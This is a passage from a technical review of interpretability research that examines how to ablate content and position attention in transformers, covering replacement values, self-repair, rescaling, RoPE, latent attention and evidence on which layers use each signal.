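The shares are rough because the scores have only two decimals, and MRPC's share comes from a total gap of 0.05. Still, their order makes sense, because tagging a word mostly requires its neighbours, which a fixed pattern can supply, while comparing two sentences requires finding matching words wherever they are. RoBERTa-base loses only 12% of its MNLI score with averaged attention, but that is three-quarters of what attention contributes.

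The probe can also make the damage look smaller. Hassid and colleagues trained the probes on the altered models, so a probe could learn to use vectors that the model's own output layer was never trained on. This allows some of the recovery that retraining would, even though the model stays frozen. The probe also reads every layer, including the lowest, where a word's identity is easy to recover. That is probably why it still tags parts of speech at 0.87 when no information passes between words. In the parser and ConViT ablations, by contrast, the part of the model that produces the answer stayed unchanged.

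The encoders did get worse by a larger margin at predicting masked words, the task BERT and its relatives were originally trained on. Hassid and colleagues report negative log perplexity, which started at around −2 and fell by 1 to 1.5. If the logarithm is natural, perplexity rose to between 2.7 and 4.5 times its original value. The score fell by only 0.44 for ELECTRA, an encoder trained to spot replaced words instead of filling in missing ones.

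They conclude that the larger drops occur because the models are specialised in this task and so less able to adapt to altered attention, not because they rely more on attention. The comparison with ELECTRA only weakly supports this. ELECTRA started at −3.51, roughly where the other models ended up after losing all their input-dependent attention, so its score had much less room to fall. Predicting a missing word may well depend on content attention that ELECTRA never learned to use for this task.

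### Zero, average, resampled and optimal values

Besides averages and zeros, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) describe resampling in *The Hydra Effect*, which replaces a component's value with the one it had on another input. They consider this probably the most principled choice, because the model actually produces every replacement value. Zeros, they note, typically fall outside a network's normal range unless it was trained with whole layers randomly switched off. Because resampling is noisy, they averaged the effects over 15 other inputs.

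A resampled value can still fail to fit the input it is placed in. For example, attention computed for "the cat slept" may never occur together with the other vectors of a sentence about share prices. Rushing and Nanda (2024) point out in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that any ablation can create a combination of internal values that no input would produce.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, add another option, a constant chosen to do as little harm as possible. Let $L(a)$ be the average loss on the test inputs when a component always outputs $a$. The optimal constant is

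$$a^* = \arg\min_a L(a)$$

Zero and the average are both constants, so neither can give a lower loss than $a^*$. Resampling can't either, because its expected loss is an average of $L(a)$ over values of $a$, and an average is never below the minimum. The optimal constant therefore gives the smallest estimate of the damage, if the search finds it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of explaining networks, starts the search at the average and trains for up to 1,000 steps. It stops early if the loss on held-out examples doesn't improve for 150 steps.

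The third row of the RoBERTa table comes close to this idea. Hassid and colleagues started from the averaged tables and adjusted them while training the probe, which raised the CoLA and MNLI scores by 0.03 and did not improve the others. When they started from the distance pattern instead, CoLA stayed at 0.08 after training and MNLI rose only to 0.68, so starting from the head's own average affected the scores more than training did.

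### Some replacements leave position attention untouched

These options suit content attention better than position attention. In ConViT, the position score depends only on the offset between two patches, so it is the same for every photograph. Replacing it with its average over photographs, or its value from another photograph, changes nothing. The same is true of the first layer of the parser, where every sentence has the same position vectors. An experimenter using either replacement would see no drop in performance and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use position. An optimal table of position scores could fail in the same way, because training could reproduce the original table.

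Removing position requires averaging over the keys too. This gives every key the same score, which is equivalent to zeroing the scores. The main alternative is to shuffle the positions among the tokens.

Replacing content scores with an average can also leave some positional information in place. Li and Janson use a separate constant for each position up to the length of their shortest prompt. If content scores tend to be higher between neighbouring words, averaging them separately for each pair of positions preserves that tendency, so the replacement for content attention contains some position attention.

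Comparing the two signals is fair only if their replacements are equally disruptive. Replacing content attention with an average and position attention with zeros would bias the result towards position mattering more. The parser and ConViT ablations avoid this bias because they switch off both signals in the same way.

### Random vectors of equal length

Gu and colleagues used another control in their small decoders. At each layer in turn, they subtracted the model's position vectors from its internal vectors and measured accuracy. They then did the same with random vectors of equal length to see how much damage any disturbance of that layer would do.

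In the model that adds position vectors to its input, removing those vectors consistently did more damage than removing random vectors. Gu and colleagues also tested a model that combines added position vectors with RoPE, where the difference disappeared after the second layer. Without the random-vector control, any drop in this model's upper layers could have been mistaken for evidence that it relies on the position vectors.

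They conclude that RoPE suppresses the position vectors and that the model stores positional information in its query and key weights instead. The upper layers might also carry position in a changed form, which subtracting the original vectors wouldn't remove.

Vectors of equal length don't necessarily disturb the model equally, either. The vectors in these models have 256 entries, and a random vector of that size typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.06 with any given direction. It therefore changes any one feature the model uses only slightly. The position vector of another, randomly chosen position would be a stricter control, since the model already uses vectors of that form.

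### When later layers make up for the loss

McGrath and colleagues found the opposite error in a version of Google DeepMind's language model Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a certain athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured the logit of the model's top answer, which is its score before the softmax.

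An attention layer affects this logit directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that respond to what it added. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the difference between the total change and the direct change:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct answer's logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have compensated for the other 0.3.

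In the middle layers of Chinchilla, such compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. It was most regular at layer 23, where the size of the direct loss explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response. McGrath and colleagues identified two ways in which it happens:

- A later attention layer contributes more than usual. When they removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, layer 20 took over part of its effect.
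- A later feed-forward network opposes the answer less than usual. Suppose attention adds 1 to a logit and a feed-forward network subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the attention also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

They call the first of these the Hydra effect. Researchers had suggested that models learn it from dropout, which forces them to cope with missing values during training, but this model was trained without dropout.

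Rushing and Nanda then tested single heads on ordinary text in several model families. They found self-repair in many of the later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens, it more than compensated for the loss of the head, so the model did better without that head.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found something similar in unaltered models. In five of seven families of open language models, each layer tends to cancel part of what the layer before it added. When they subtracted a layer's contribution before it reached the next layer, the next layer partly restored it, most strongly in the earlier layers. They caution that such a large change creates states that don't arise in normal use, and that the restoration may have a different cause from the cancelling.

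Whether compensation counts as an error depends on the question. A measurement of how much the model relies on a signal should include compensation by other layers. But a small drop in performance doesn't show that the intact model hardly used the signal, because other layers may have compensated for its loss.

### Rescaling can look like compensation

Some self-repair comes from a simple rescaling. Before computing its logits, a language model divides the final vector by a measure $S$ of its size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the division shrinks everything else less than before. If $S'$ is the size after the removal, and nothing else responds, Rushing and Nanda show that

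$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15 and the vector shrinks so that $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.50, even though no later layer has compensated for the head. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but describe this as an indication rather than a precise figure.

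The replacement value also affects the result. One head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, was tested on the tokens where it contributed most. Replacing its output with resampled values shrank the final vector on 91% of these tokens, compared with 99% for averages and 100% for zeros. In another head, zeroing the output could raise the correct answer's logit even when the head had been supporting that answer, so an unfamiliar state can make the damage look smaller as well as larger.

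Switching off content or position attention could have the same effect, because it can spread a head's attention over many tokens. If a head gives equal weight to 25 mutually perpendicular value vectors of length 1, its output has length only 0.2.

### Which results each error affects most

Compensation is the greater danger when an experimenter alters only one or two layers, because the others still have the signal. Removing the signal from every layer means that none can use it to compensate, but it also moves the internal vectors further from anything seen in training, so the damage from unfamiliar states is likely to be greatest. The parser's large loss without position attention and ConViT's collapse without content attention both came from removing the signal from every layer, so either could overstate how much the model uses it.

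Compensation can also distort a comparison between early and late layers. No later layer can correct a change in the last one, but McGrath and colleagues saw strong compensation in the middle of the network. Removing a signal from one layer at a time could therefore do more damage near the output, even if the signal mattered equally in every layer. The two halves of the parser seem to compensate for each other's loss of content attention, but not enough to change their ranking.

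Compensation would be a more serious problem if it favoured one of the signals. Rushing and Nanda mention anecdotally that heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to be subject to self-repair. Such heads direct attention by position. If this holds generally, ablation would understate reliance on content more than reliance on position. But all this evidence comes from removing whole heads or layers in language models, and compensation for a missing content or position score could be weaker or stronger.

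### Controls for a content-position ablation

A sound ablation needs more runs than either of the original experiments included, but none of them requires training the model again:

- Switch off both signals together, which supplies the baseline missing from both original experiments.
- Use at least two replacement values for each signal. For content, these could be zero and the scores from another sentence of the same length. For position, they could be zero and the scores obtained after shuffling the positions. If the ranking changes with the replacement, the experiment hasn't established a ranking.
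- Disturb the same layers at random. The experimenter can add random numbers to the scores until the attention weights shift as much as they do when the signal is off, and repeat this with several sets of numbers. Only damage beyond this level counts as evidence of reliance on that signal.
- Remove each signal from single layers, from groups of layers and from all of them, to check for compensation.
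- Repeat the main runs with the scale factors $S$ held at their values from the intact model. Rushing and Nanda suggest this as a way of limiting the effect of rescaling.
- Keep the output part of the model as it is. If the task requires a probe, train it on the intact model and use it unchanged on the altered one, then report the score of a retrained probe separately.

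## Can content and position be separated cleanly, including in current language models?

Content and position can be only partly separated. The factored parser keeps its two attention scores apart within a layer, but after the first layer, the position half of its vectors also contains information about the words. In models that add position vectors to their input, an experimenter has to estimate which part of a vector represents position, and every method for doing this relies on assumptions. Most current language models use RoPE, whose attention scores contain no separate position term that could be set to zero. Some designs give position its own channel, which makes them the most similar to the parser.

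### Leakage in the factored parser

In Kitaev and Klein's parser, the word half and the position half of a vector have separate weight matrices but share each head's attention weights. In the first layer, these weights are

$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\big(q_i^{(c)} \cdot k_j^{(c)} + q_i^{(p)} \cdot k_j^{(p)}\big)$$

With one head, and leaving out normalisation, the position half of token $i$ after the attention step is therefore

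$$x_i^{(p)} = p_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\, M^{(p)} p_j$$

where $M^{(p)}$ combines the position blocks of the value and output matrices. The only vectors on the right are position vectors, but the weights $a_{ij}$ depend on the words. The second layer computes its position score from $x_i^{(p)}$, so that score depends on the words too.

The invented head from "the dog chased the cat" illustrates this. Based on content alone, "chased" gives each noun a weight of 0.42 and each other word 0.06. Suppose a position vector is just the position's number and $M^{(p)}$ leaves it unchanged. The head then adds an average position of 3.36 to the position half of "chased". In "dogs often chased the cat", "chased" is still the third of five words, but the nouns are now first and last, so the average is 3.00. From the second layer on, the "position" score can therefore differ between the two sentences.

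Layer normalisation may cause a second leak. After every attention and feed-forward step, the parser subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Kitaev and Klein describe splitting the weight matrices and the feed-forward networks, but not this step. If normalisation covers all 1,024 entries together, the size of the content half affects the position half. For example, suppose the entries in both halves have a mean of zero and a typical size of 1. If the content entries grow to 3, the standard deviation rises from 1 to 2.24, and the position entries shrink by a factor of 2.24. The position score multiplies entries from two words, so if both words change this way, the score falls by a factor of five.

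Leakage does little to weaken the parser's main result. When content attention is off in all eight layers, the first layer's attention weights depend only on position, so no content enters the position halves in that layer or any later one. When position attention is off in all eight layers, the word halves never receive information about order. Apart from a possible effect of normalisation, the scores of 90.84 and 72.45 therefore come from attention with one kind of information completely removed.

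The comparison between layers is less clean. When content attention is off only in layers 5–8, the lower layers have already mixed content into the position halves, and the upper layers can still use it through their position scores, so the loss of 1.38 points may be too small. When content attention is off only in layers 1–4, those layers have no such substitute, and the upper layers receive position halves unlike those they had in training, so the loss of 0.33 points may be too large. Both effects would understate how much more the upper layers depend on content than the lower layers do, but the upper layers still had the larger loss.

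Kitaev and Klein didn't measure the leak. A simple test would be to run pairs of unrelated sentences of the same length through the parser and compare their position halves. The leak could also be prevented. Their position-only parser computed every layer's queries and keys from the original position vectors instead of the layer's input, and a factored parser that did this only for its position scores would have no leak in them.

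### Separating the two by averaging over texts

GPT-2 adds position vectors to its token embeddings, and its weight matrices aren't built to keep the two separate, so its vectors aren't divided into a content half and a position half. In the first layer we know both vectors that went into each sum, but in later layers we see only the result after content and position have been mixed.

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, estimate the position part by averaging. They run a trained model on thousands of texts and record the vector $h_{c,t}$ of the token at position $t$ in text $c$, for every layer. They then split it into four parts:

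$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the vectors. The position part $\text{pos}_t$ is the average over all texts at position $t$, minus $\mu$. The context part $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average over all positions in text $c$, minus $\mu$, and mostly reflects the text's topic. The residual is what remains. Song and Zhong count the context part and the residual together as content when they analyse attention.

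Because the texts have different words at position 50, the words should average out and leave what position 50 contributes in every text. Substituting the two parts into the attention score gives the same four-term expansion, but for any layer. Song and Zhong found that the position-with-position term accounted for most of the pattern in a GPT-2 head that attends to neighbouring tokens, while the content term accounted for most of it in heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current token or to the token after that copy. They plotted these terms without removing any. For an ablation, one would subtract $\text{pos}_t$ from the vectors that produce the queries and keys but leave the values unchanged.

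The method assumes that the mix of words is the same at every position. If many of the texts begin with a title or a date, the average at the first few positions includes their effect, so subtracting that average removes content as well as position. Cutting the texts at random points would reduce this problem.

It also assumes that position has the same effect in every text. In this example, each vector is a single number, and the number rises faster in text B than in text A:

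| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text A | 1 | 3 |
| Text B | 5 | 9 |
| Average of both texts | 3 | 6 |
| Text A without the position part | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Text B without the position part | 6.5 | 7.5 |

After the subtraction, both positions have an average of 4.5, but they still differ within each text, and a head could use that difference. A token's place in its sentence has a similar effect. The third word of a sentence can be at position 3 in one text and position 80 in another, so the contribution of sentence place mostly averages out of $\text{pos}_t$ and is counted as content. Song and Zhong acknowledge that the residual isn't negligible and leave its study to later work.

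They also report how large the position part is in different models. The figures compare it with the full vectors, along the direction in which each varies most, and average the result over layers:

| Model | How it encodes position | Relative size of the position part |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Vectors added to the input | 0.84 |
| BERT | Vectors added to the input | 0.78 |
| BLOOM | ALiBi | 0.30 |
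| Llama 2 | RoPE | 0.14 |

Llama 2 gets position mainly from RoPE, which adds nothing to the residual stream. A head rotates its queries and keys only after computing them from the vectors that Song and Zhong averaged, so the averages don't include the rotation. They therefore don't show that Llama 2 hardly uses position, and subtracting the position part would leave RoPE untouched.

Position and context also separate more cleanly in GPT-2 than in Llama 2. In GPT-2 the two parts are almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.05, so removing one barely changes the other. In Llama 2 the average is 0.19, above the roughly 0.1 that Song and Zhong give for random vectors.

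### Position kernels in GPT-2

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* separates the two signals in the first layer of GPT-2 Small from the model's weights, without averaging over texts. The obstacle is again normalisation. GPT-2 divides each vector by its length before computing the keys, so a token with word vector $w_i$ and position vector $p_i$ has the key

$$k_i = \frac{\sqrt{d}\,(w_i + p_i)\,W_K}{\lVert w_i + p_i \rVert}$$

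where $d$ is the number of entries. The length in the denominator depends on the word and the position together, so the key isn't a word part plus a position part.

The paper gets around this with two approximations. For the word part, it uses the length the vector would have if the word stood at the query's position. For the position part, it uses a length calculated from a typical word. The key then becomes a sum of the two parts, and typically only about 5% of the attention weight moves to other tokens.

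The paper calls the softmax of the position scores alone a positional kernel. This is the attention pattern the head would have if every token were the same word. An experimenter would switch position off by replacing the kernel with a flat one, and switch content off by using the kernel as the attention pattern.

The 5% error covers only six of the layer's twelve heads, all with kernels that fade slowly with distance. The heads that attend to nearby tokens would presumably change most if position were removed, and the paper gives no error for them. An ablation should therefore use the model with approximated keys and nothing removed as its baseline, so that the approximation error isn't counted as reliance.

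The kernel also depends partly on content, because the paper splits the keys but keeps the query whole, and the query depends on the current word. The kernel therefore includes the cross term that pairs the query's content with the key's position. According to the paper, the kernels change only slightly with the current word, which suggests that this term is small, but flattening the kernel would remove it along with position attention.

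The method doesn't extend directly to later layers, where earlier attention has already mixed the vectors. One could average the keys at each position over many texts and compute a kernel from the averages, but that reintroduces the assumptions of the averaging method.

### RoPE has no position term

For each pair $m$ of numbers that RoPE rotates, let $\varphi_m$ be the angle from the query to the key before rotation and $\theta_m$ the angle per position. The score is then

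$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \lVert q_m \rVert\, \lVert k_m \rVert \cos\big(\varphi_m - (i-j)\,\theta_m\big)$$

The lengths and the angles $\varphi_m$ come from the queries and keys, and so mostly from content. The distance $i-j$ appears only inside the cosine, which is multiplied by the lengths, so no part of the sum depends on distance alone. If the query or key is zero, the score is zero at every distance.

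In the earlier example, a single pair turns by one radian per position. Suppose the query and key each have length 1. If the key points the same way as the query, its score falls from 1 at distance 0 to −0.99 at distance 3. If it points the opposite way, the score rises from −1 to 0.99 over the same distance. The same rotation favours near tokens in the first case and distant ones in the second, so the head's preferred distance depends on what the tokens are.

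The obvious way to switch position off is to leave the queries and keys unrotated. This sets every key's distance to zero in the formula, so the head scores all tokens as if they were at the query's own position. That differs from removing a positional preference, because in normal use only a token's own key is at distance zero. A head that always attends to the previous token may never have had to distinguish between many keys at that distance.

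Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, made this change in every layer of three language models. They didn't measure accuracy. They asked how much a token's absolute position, counted from the start of the text, helps to predict attention scores once the distance between the two tokens is known. The table gives the additional share of the variance that it explains, averaged over heads:

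| Model | Intact | No rotation | No causal mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.43% | 4.13% | 0.51% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.53% | 4.96% | 0.14% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.82% | 3.91% | 0.22% |

Without rotation, absolute position explains two to three times as much of the variation. Ruscio and colleagues conclude that the vectors in the residual stream already contain position information, which the rotation partly obscures. Part of the increase may occur because removing the rotation also removes variation due to distance, so the same amount of variation due to absolute position becomes a larger share of the total. In either case, attention without rotation still depends on position.

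Content attention is easier to switch off in a rotary model. The experimenter averages all of a head's queries over many texts and positions, does the same for its keys, and uses the two averages $\bar q$ and $\bar k$ for every token. The score becomes $\bar q^\top R_{j-i}\,\bar k$, which depends only on distance. But the rest of the score isn't free of position. With $\tilde q$ and $\tilde k$ for the differences from the averages, it expands into

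$$q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, k_j = \bar q^\top R_{j-i}\,\bar k + \tilde q_i^\top R_{j-i}\,\bar k + \bar q^\top R_{j-i}\,\tilde k_j + \tilde q_i^\top R_{j-i}\,\tilde k_j$$

Subtracting the first term leaves three others, all of which still contain the rotation.

A head can also depend strongly on distance even when its average pattern is flat. If half of the head's keys point the same way as the query and half point the opposite way, as in the example above, the keys average to zero and the pattern is flat. Yet each key's score swings from one extreme to the other within three positions.

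Replacing content with an average and setting the position rotation to zero are different kinds of intervention, so the resulting drops in accuracy aren't directly comparable.

### The causal mask still supplies order

Unlike the parser and ConViT's gated layers, most language models have a causal mask, which remains a source of order when the rotation is off. Counting positions from 1, the attention weight is

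$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad j \le i$$

The sum in the denominator has $i$ terms, so it usually grows with the token's position even if the scores contain no position information.

When all the attention scores are equal, the token at position $i$ gives a weight of $1/i$ to each token it can see. If the text begins with a start marker whose value vector is $v$, the head's output includes $v/i$, which is $0.25v$ at position 4 and $0.20v$ at position 5. The next layer can estimate the position from the size of this contribution. Telling neighboring positions apart becomes difficult later in the text, because the weights at positions 100 and 101 are 0.0100 and 0.0099.

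Ruscio and colleagues found the same pattern. Absolute position explains 25% to 31% of the variance for the first five tokens and only about a quarter as much for the next seven. They also point out that the first token can attend only to itself, so if it is always the same start marker, its vector in each layer is identical in every text. They confirmed this for Llama and Mistral on eight prompts. Later tokens therefore have a fixed reference point.

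When Ruscio and colleagues removed the mask, the share that absolute position explained fell to between 9% and 35% of its original value. They attribute the lost part to the mask and the rest to position information in the residual stream. This division is only approximate, because their measure uses the scores before the softmax, where the mask has no direct effect. The mask can change those scores only through the residual stream from earlier layers. They also note that the models had never run without a mask in training.

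Measuring next-token accuracy requires the causal mask, because without it each token could attend to the token that the model has to predict. In a decoder, "position off" can therefore only mean that the explicit position encoding is off.

### Latent attention

Multi-head latent attention, which the company DeepSeek introduced in its model DeepSeek-V2, comes closer to the parser's design. Its purpose is to save memory when the model generates text. The model compresses each token's vector into a short latent vector and computes the values and most of each key from it. The rest of the key comes directly from the token's full vector and carries RoPE. The score is a sum of two parts:

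$$s_{ij} = q_i^{\text{plain}} \cdot k_j^{\text{plain}} + \big(R_i\, q_i^{\text{rot}}\big) \cdot \big(R_j\, k_j^{\text{rot}}\big)$$

In the model that S and colleagues trained, with 114 million parameters, 48 of the 64 entries of each key are plain and 16 are rotated. They tested what the latent vector contains by training linear probes to predict properties of a token from it. For comparison, they trained the same probes on the full vector. These are the accuracies at layer 12:

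| Property | Latent vector | Full vector |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the token is a character in the story | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Part of speech | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| Which token it is | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| Position, in 16 ranges | 21.7% | 37.2% |

The probe on the latent vector is right 21.7% of the time, more than three times the 6.25% expected from guessing among 16 ranges. Its margin over chance is half that of the full vector. S and colleagues nevertheless describe 21.7% as barely above chance and conclude that the latent vector represents only content. The passages had 128 tokens, so each range is eight tokens wide if the ranges are equal, and the result doesn't show whether the latent vector distinguishes neighbouring tokens.

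The rotated channel also mixes content and position. Its keys are computed from the full vector, from which a probe can identify the token 96.5% of the time, so a head could use this channel to match words. Slowly rotating pairs of entries are especially suited to this because they hardly turn over short distances and act almost like unrotated entries.

The study doesn't switch off either content attention or position attention. In its closest experiment, S and colleagues added noise to the vectors of a few early tokens and recorded how much the latent vectors changed in each layer. They then weighted the change by the drop in the model's probability for the correct next token. They stress that this measures a correlation and doesn't establish a cause. Their evidence also comes from a single training run of a model roughly 2,000 times smaller than DeepSeek-V2.

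A proper ablation would remove one of the two scores and leave the latent vector intact, since the values also come from it. Zeroing the rotated score removes all the explicit distance information from a layer's attention, but also any word matching in the rotated entries, so the drop in accuracy may overstate reliance on position. A second run could keep those entries and set only their rotation to zero. If accuracy fell much less in that run, the rotated score probably carried content too. Zeroing the plain score leaves some content attention in place, so it may understate reliance on content.

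### One partly rotated head in Pythia-1B

The bracket-matching head in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* is in the second-to-last layer of Pythia-1B, an open language model with 16 layers. The model rotates only 64 of the 256 entries in each query and key. The head's strongest attention falls on the matching bracket in 17.57% of cases with all the entries, 15.27% with only the unrotated ones, and 0.041% with only the rotated ones.

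The unrotated entries alone therefore keep 87% of the hits. The rotated entries alone do far worse than chance, since picking a token at random from these windows of 80 would be right at least 1.25% of the time. They must consistently direct the head to other tokens. They may favour the current token or the one just before it, which the count excludes because it covers only brackets 2 to 24 positions away. They still help a little when combined with the unrotated entries, perhaps by favouring the nearer of two brackets that match equally well in content.

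The unrotated entries can still carry position information from the residual stream, so in a second experiment the researchers changed content while keeping position fixed. They replaced the matching bracket's key with the key of a different type of opening bracket at the same position in another string. Both keys have the same rotation, so any change in attention comes from what the keys contain. Over 6,212 pairs, average attention to the matching bracket fell 65.5%, from 0.1833 to 0.0632.

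The new key also belongs to an opening bracket, so the swap preserves whatever content the two keys share. The remaining third therefore isn't a measure of position attention. But this kind of test doesn't require a separate position term, so it would work just as well in a model that rotates every entry.

These figures describe where one head attends, not how well Pythia-1B completes brackets. The paper does show that the head matters for the task. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, from 61.4%, when the directions that represent the answer were removed from the head's output. But this test doesn't measure how much each of the two parts of the attention score contributes. That would require running the model with each part switched off in turn and counting the closing brackets it gets right.

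## Do other measurements also find position early and content late?

Other measurements partly support this pattern. In GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, many heads in the early layers attend by position, and heads that attend by content are more common in later layers. But GPT-2's most strictly positional head is in the fifth of its 12 layers, and when Gemma-2-2B looks something up in a list, it uses position and content in the same middle layers.

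"Position early, content late" combines the claims that position attention fades with depth and that content attention grows with depth. Either could be true while the other kind of attention stays level. Kitaev and Klein's layer sweep tested only content attention. ConViT's gates can't separate the two claims either, because giving more weight to content means giving less to position. Methods that don't remove a score can test each claim separately, though each method has its own limitations.

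### How much attention varies between texts

If a head attends by position alone, its attention weights are the same for every text. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, turned this into a measure called attention variability. For each pair of positions $i$ and $j$, they averaged the attention weight over all sentences $x$ to get $\bar\alpha_{ij}$, then added up how far the individual sentences depart from it:

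$$\text{variability} = \frac{\sum_x \sum_i \sum_{j\le i} |\alpha_{ij}(x) - \bar\alpha_{ij}|}{2\sum_x \sum_i \sum_{j\le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. A head that always attends to the previous token scores 0. If a head gives all its attention to one matching word, and that word is equally likely to be in any of $n$ places, it scores $1 - 1/n$, which is 0.5 for two places and 0.8 for five.

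Vig and Belinkov calculated this for the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, using the first ten tokens of Wikipedia sentences. Many heads in the initial layers had low scores, which supports the claim about position. But the lowest score, 0.004, came from a head in the fifth layer that attends to the previous token.

A low score doesn't always mean that a head uses position. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens also scores close to 0, although it prefers no position. One of Vig and Belinkov's two first-layer example heads does roughly this.

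They also left out attention to the first token of each sentence, which received 57% of all attention on average. They regard it as a default target when a head has nothing relevant to attend to. The initial layers give this token little attention, so leaving it out mostly affects the later layers. If a late head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and 0.1 to a matching word that could be in any of five places, its variability is 0.8 without the first token and 0.08 with it. Part of the contrast between early and late layers may therefore come from excluding the first token.

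### Swapping blocks of text

In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) devised a test that separates positional heads from heads with no preference. They swap two blocks of the input and check whether the attention stays in the same place or moves with the words.

For example, suppose a head's average attention to two blocks is in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. After the swap, a purely positional head still has 0.9 and 0.1, so the cosine similarity with the original pair is 1. A head that follows content has 0.1 and 0.9, so the similarity is 0.22. A head that attends evenly to both blocks has the same values before and after, so it looks both positional and content-driven.

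Urrutia and colleagues prove that only nearly even attention can look like both. Let $\lambda$ be the attention scores that the last of $n$ tokens gives to the others. Let $\delta^{\text{pos}}$ collect the changes in score when the words are rearranged and the positions stay fixed, and $\delta^{\text{sym}}$ the changes when each word keeps its content but gets a new position. Over all possible rearrangements,

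$$\text{Var}(\lambda) \le \frac{\lVert\delta^{\text{pos}}\rVert^2 + \lVert\delta^{\text{sym}}\rVert^2}{(n-1)!\,(n-1)}$$

If neither kind of change affects the scores much, the right side is small and the scores must be nearly equal.

Gemma-2-2B was given a list of 256 people and their favourite colours, followed by a question about one person. Early heads tended to attend by position and later heads by content. This agrees with both claims, and it doesn't result from counting evenly spread attention as positional. However, this is one artificial task, and the scores describe where heads attend, not whether that attention helps the model answer.

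The positional heads also used faster-rotating RoPE pairs than the heads that followed content. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) had already linked fast pairs to robust positional patterns in Gemma 7B.

### A single early head that handles position

Gu and colleagues give the clearest evidence that early position attention can affect accuracy. Removing one first-layer head from their six-layer RoPE decoder lowered its accuracy at judging the distance between two trigger words by about 60%. They call this the single-head deposit pattern. Accuracy stayed close to its best in models trained with RoPE in only one or two heads, so this task requires very few positional heads.

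They explain the head's location by the way training works. The learning signal starts at the output and passes down through the layers. If one head has a small lead over the others in the strength of this signal, the lead grows on the way:

$$\text{Margin}_l \ge \text{Margin}_L \prod_{k=l}^{L-1} \gamma_k, \qquad \gamma_k > 1$$

For example, if the growth factor were 1.5 per layer, a lead in layer 6 would be at least 7.6 times as large in layer 1. The proof relies on idealised assumptions about early training, so it may explain the pattern but doesn't guarantee that every RoPE model will develop it.

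Changing the position scheme changed the pattern. Gu and colleagues compared RoPE with latent attention and with a model that had no position encoding. The second task was to count trigger words, for which their positions don't matter:

| Model | Accuracy on distances | Accuracy on counting |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 92.64 | 69.43 |
| Latent attention | 88.34 | 97.41 |
| No position encoding | 3.51 | 77.69 |

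Gu and colleagues removed one head at a time from the model with latent attention and found that no single head was indispensable. They conclude that the model spreads its handling of position across heads. But they would have seen the same result if two heads could each handle position alone, because removing one would leave the other. The experiment therefore doesn't show which layers of that model use position.

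The pattern was also absent in a model without position encoding, but that model answered only 3.51% of the distance questions correctly, so its accuracy could hardly fall. The counting task is better evidence that the pattern depends on the task, because the RoPE model trained on it had no dominant head. When Gu and colleagues added position vectors to the input of a RoPE model, the pattern weakened in the first layer and reappeared in deeper ones, even though the task was still to report distances.

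The distance task also favours an early solution, because the model can recognise the trigger words from their input vectors and the first layer therefore has enough information to locate them. To find the third noun phrase in a sentence, the model would first have to work out where the phrases were.

### Important positional heads and an assumed threshold

Positional heads often matter a great deal within their own layer. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), a study of translation models, calls a head positional if its largest weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice these heads attend to a neighbouring token, and they are largely the same heads that matter most to the output. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) finds the same in language models, where almost every previous-token head is by far the most important head in its layer. It also finds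 heads near the bottom of the network that join the pieces of a split word. Neither paper's ranking of heads shows that position matters less in higher layers, because both rank heads only against others in the same layer.

Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Basin*, state the whole pattern as a mathematical proposition. Below some layer $L^*$, position causes more of the variation in attention than content does, and above it content causes more. They derive this from an assumption about the expected attention to place $p$ in layer $l$:

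$$\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha_p^{(l)}\big] = f(p) + \epsilon_p^{(l)}$$

The position part $f(p)$ has no layer index, so it is the same in every layer by assumption, and only the content part can change. The proposition therefore can't show that position attention fades with depth.

Yi and colleagues' experiment is indirect too. They retrieved five documents for each question and used the attention of different layers to decide where to put the most important one. Answers were most accurate when they used the shallowest layers, so early attention is a good guide to the places a model favours. But those preferences also depend on content. The models attended most to the first and last documents, and removing punctuation, capital letters and document labels eliminated this pattern.

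### Content attention is not only late

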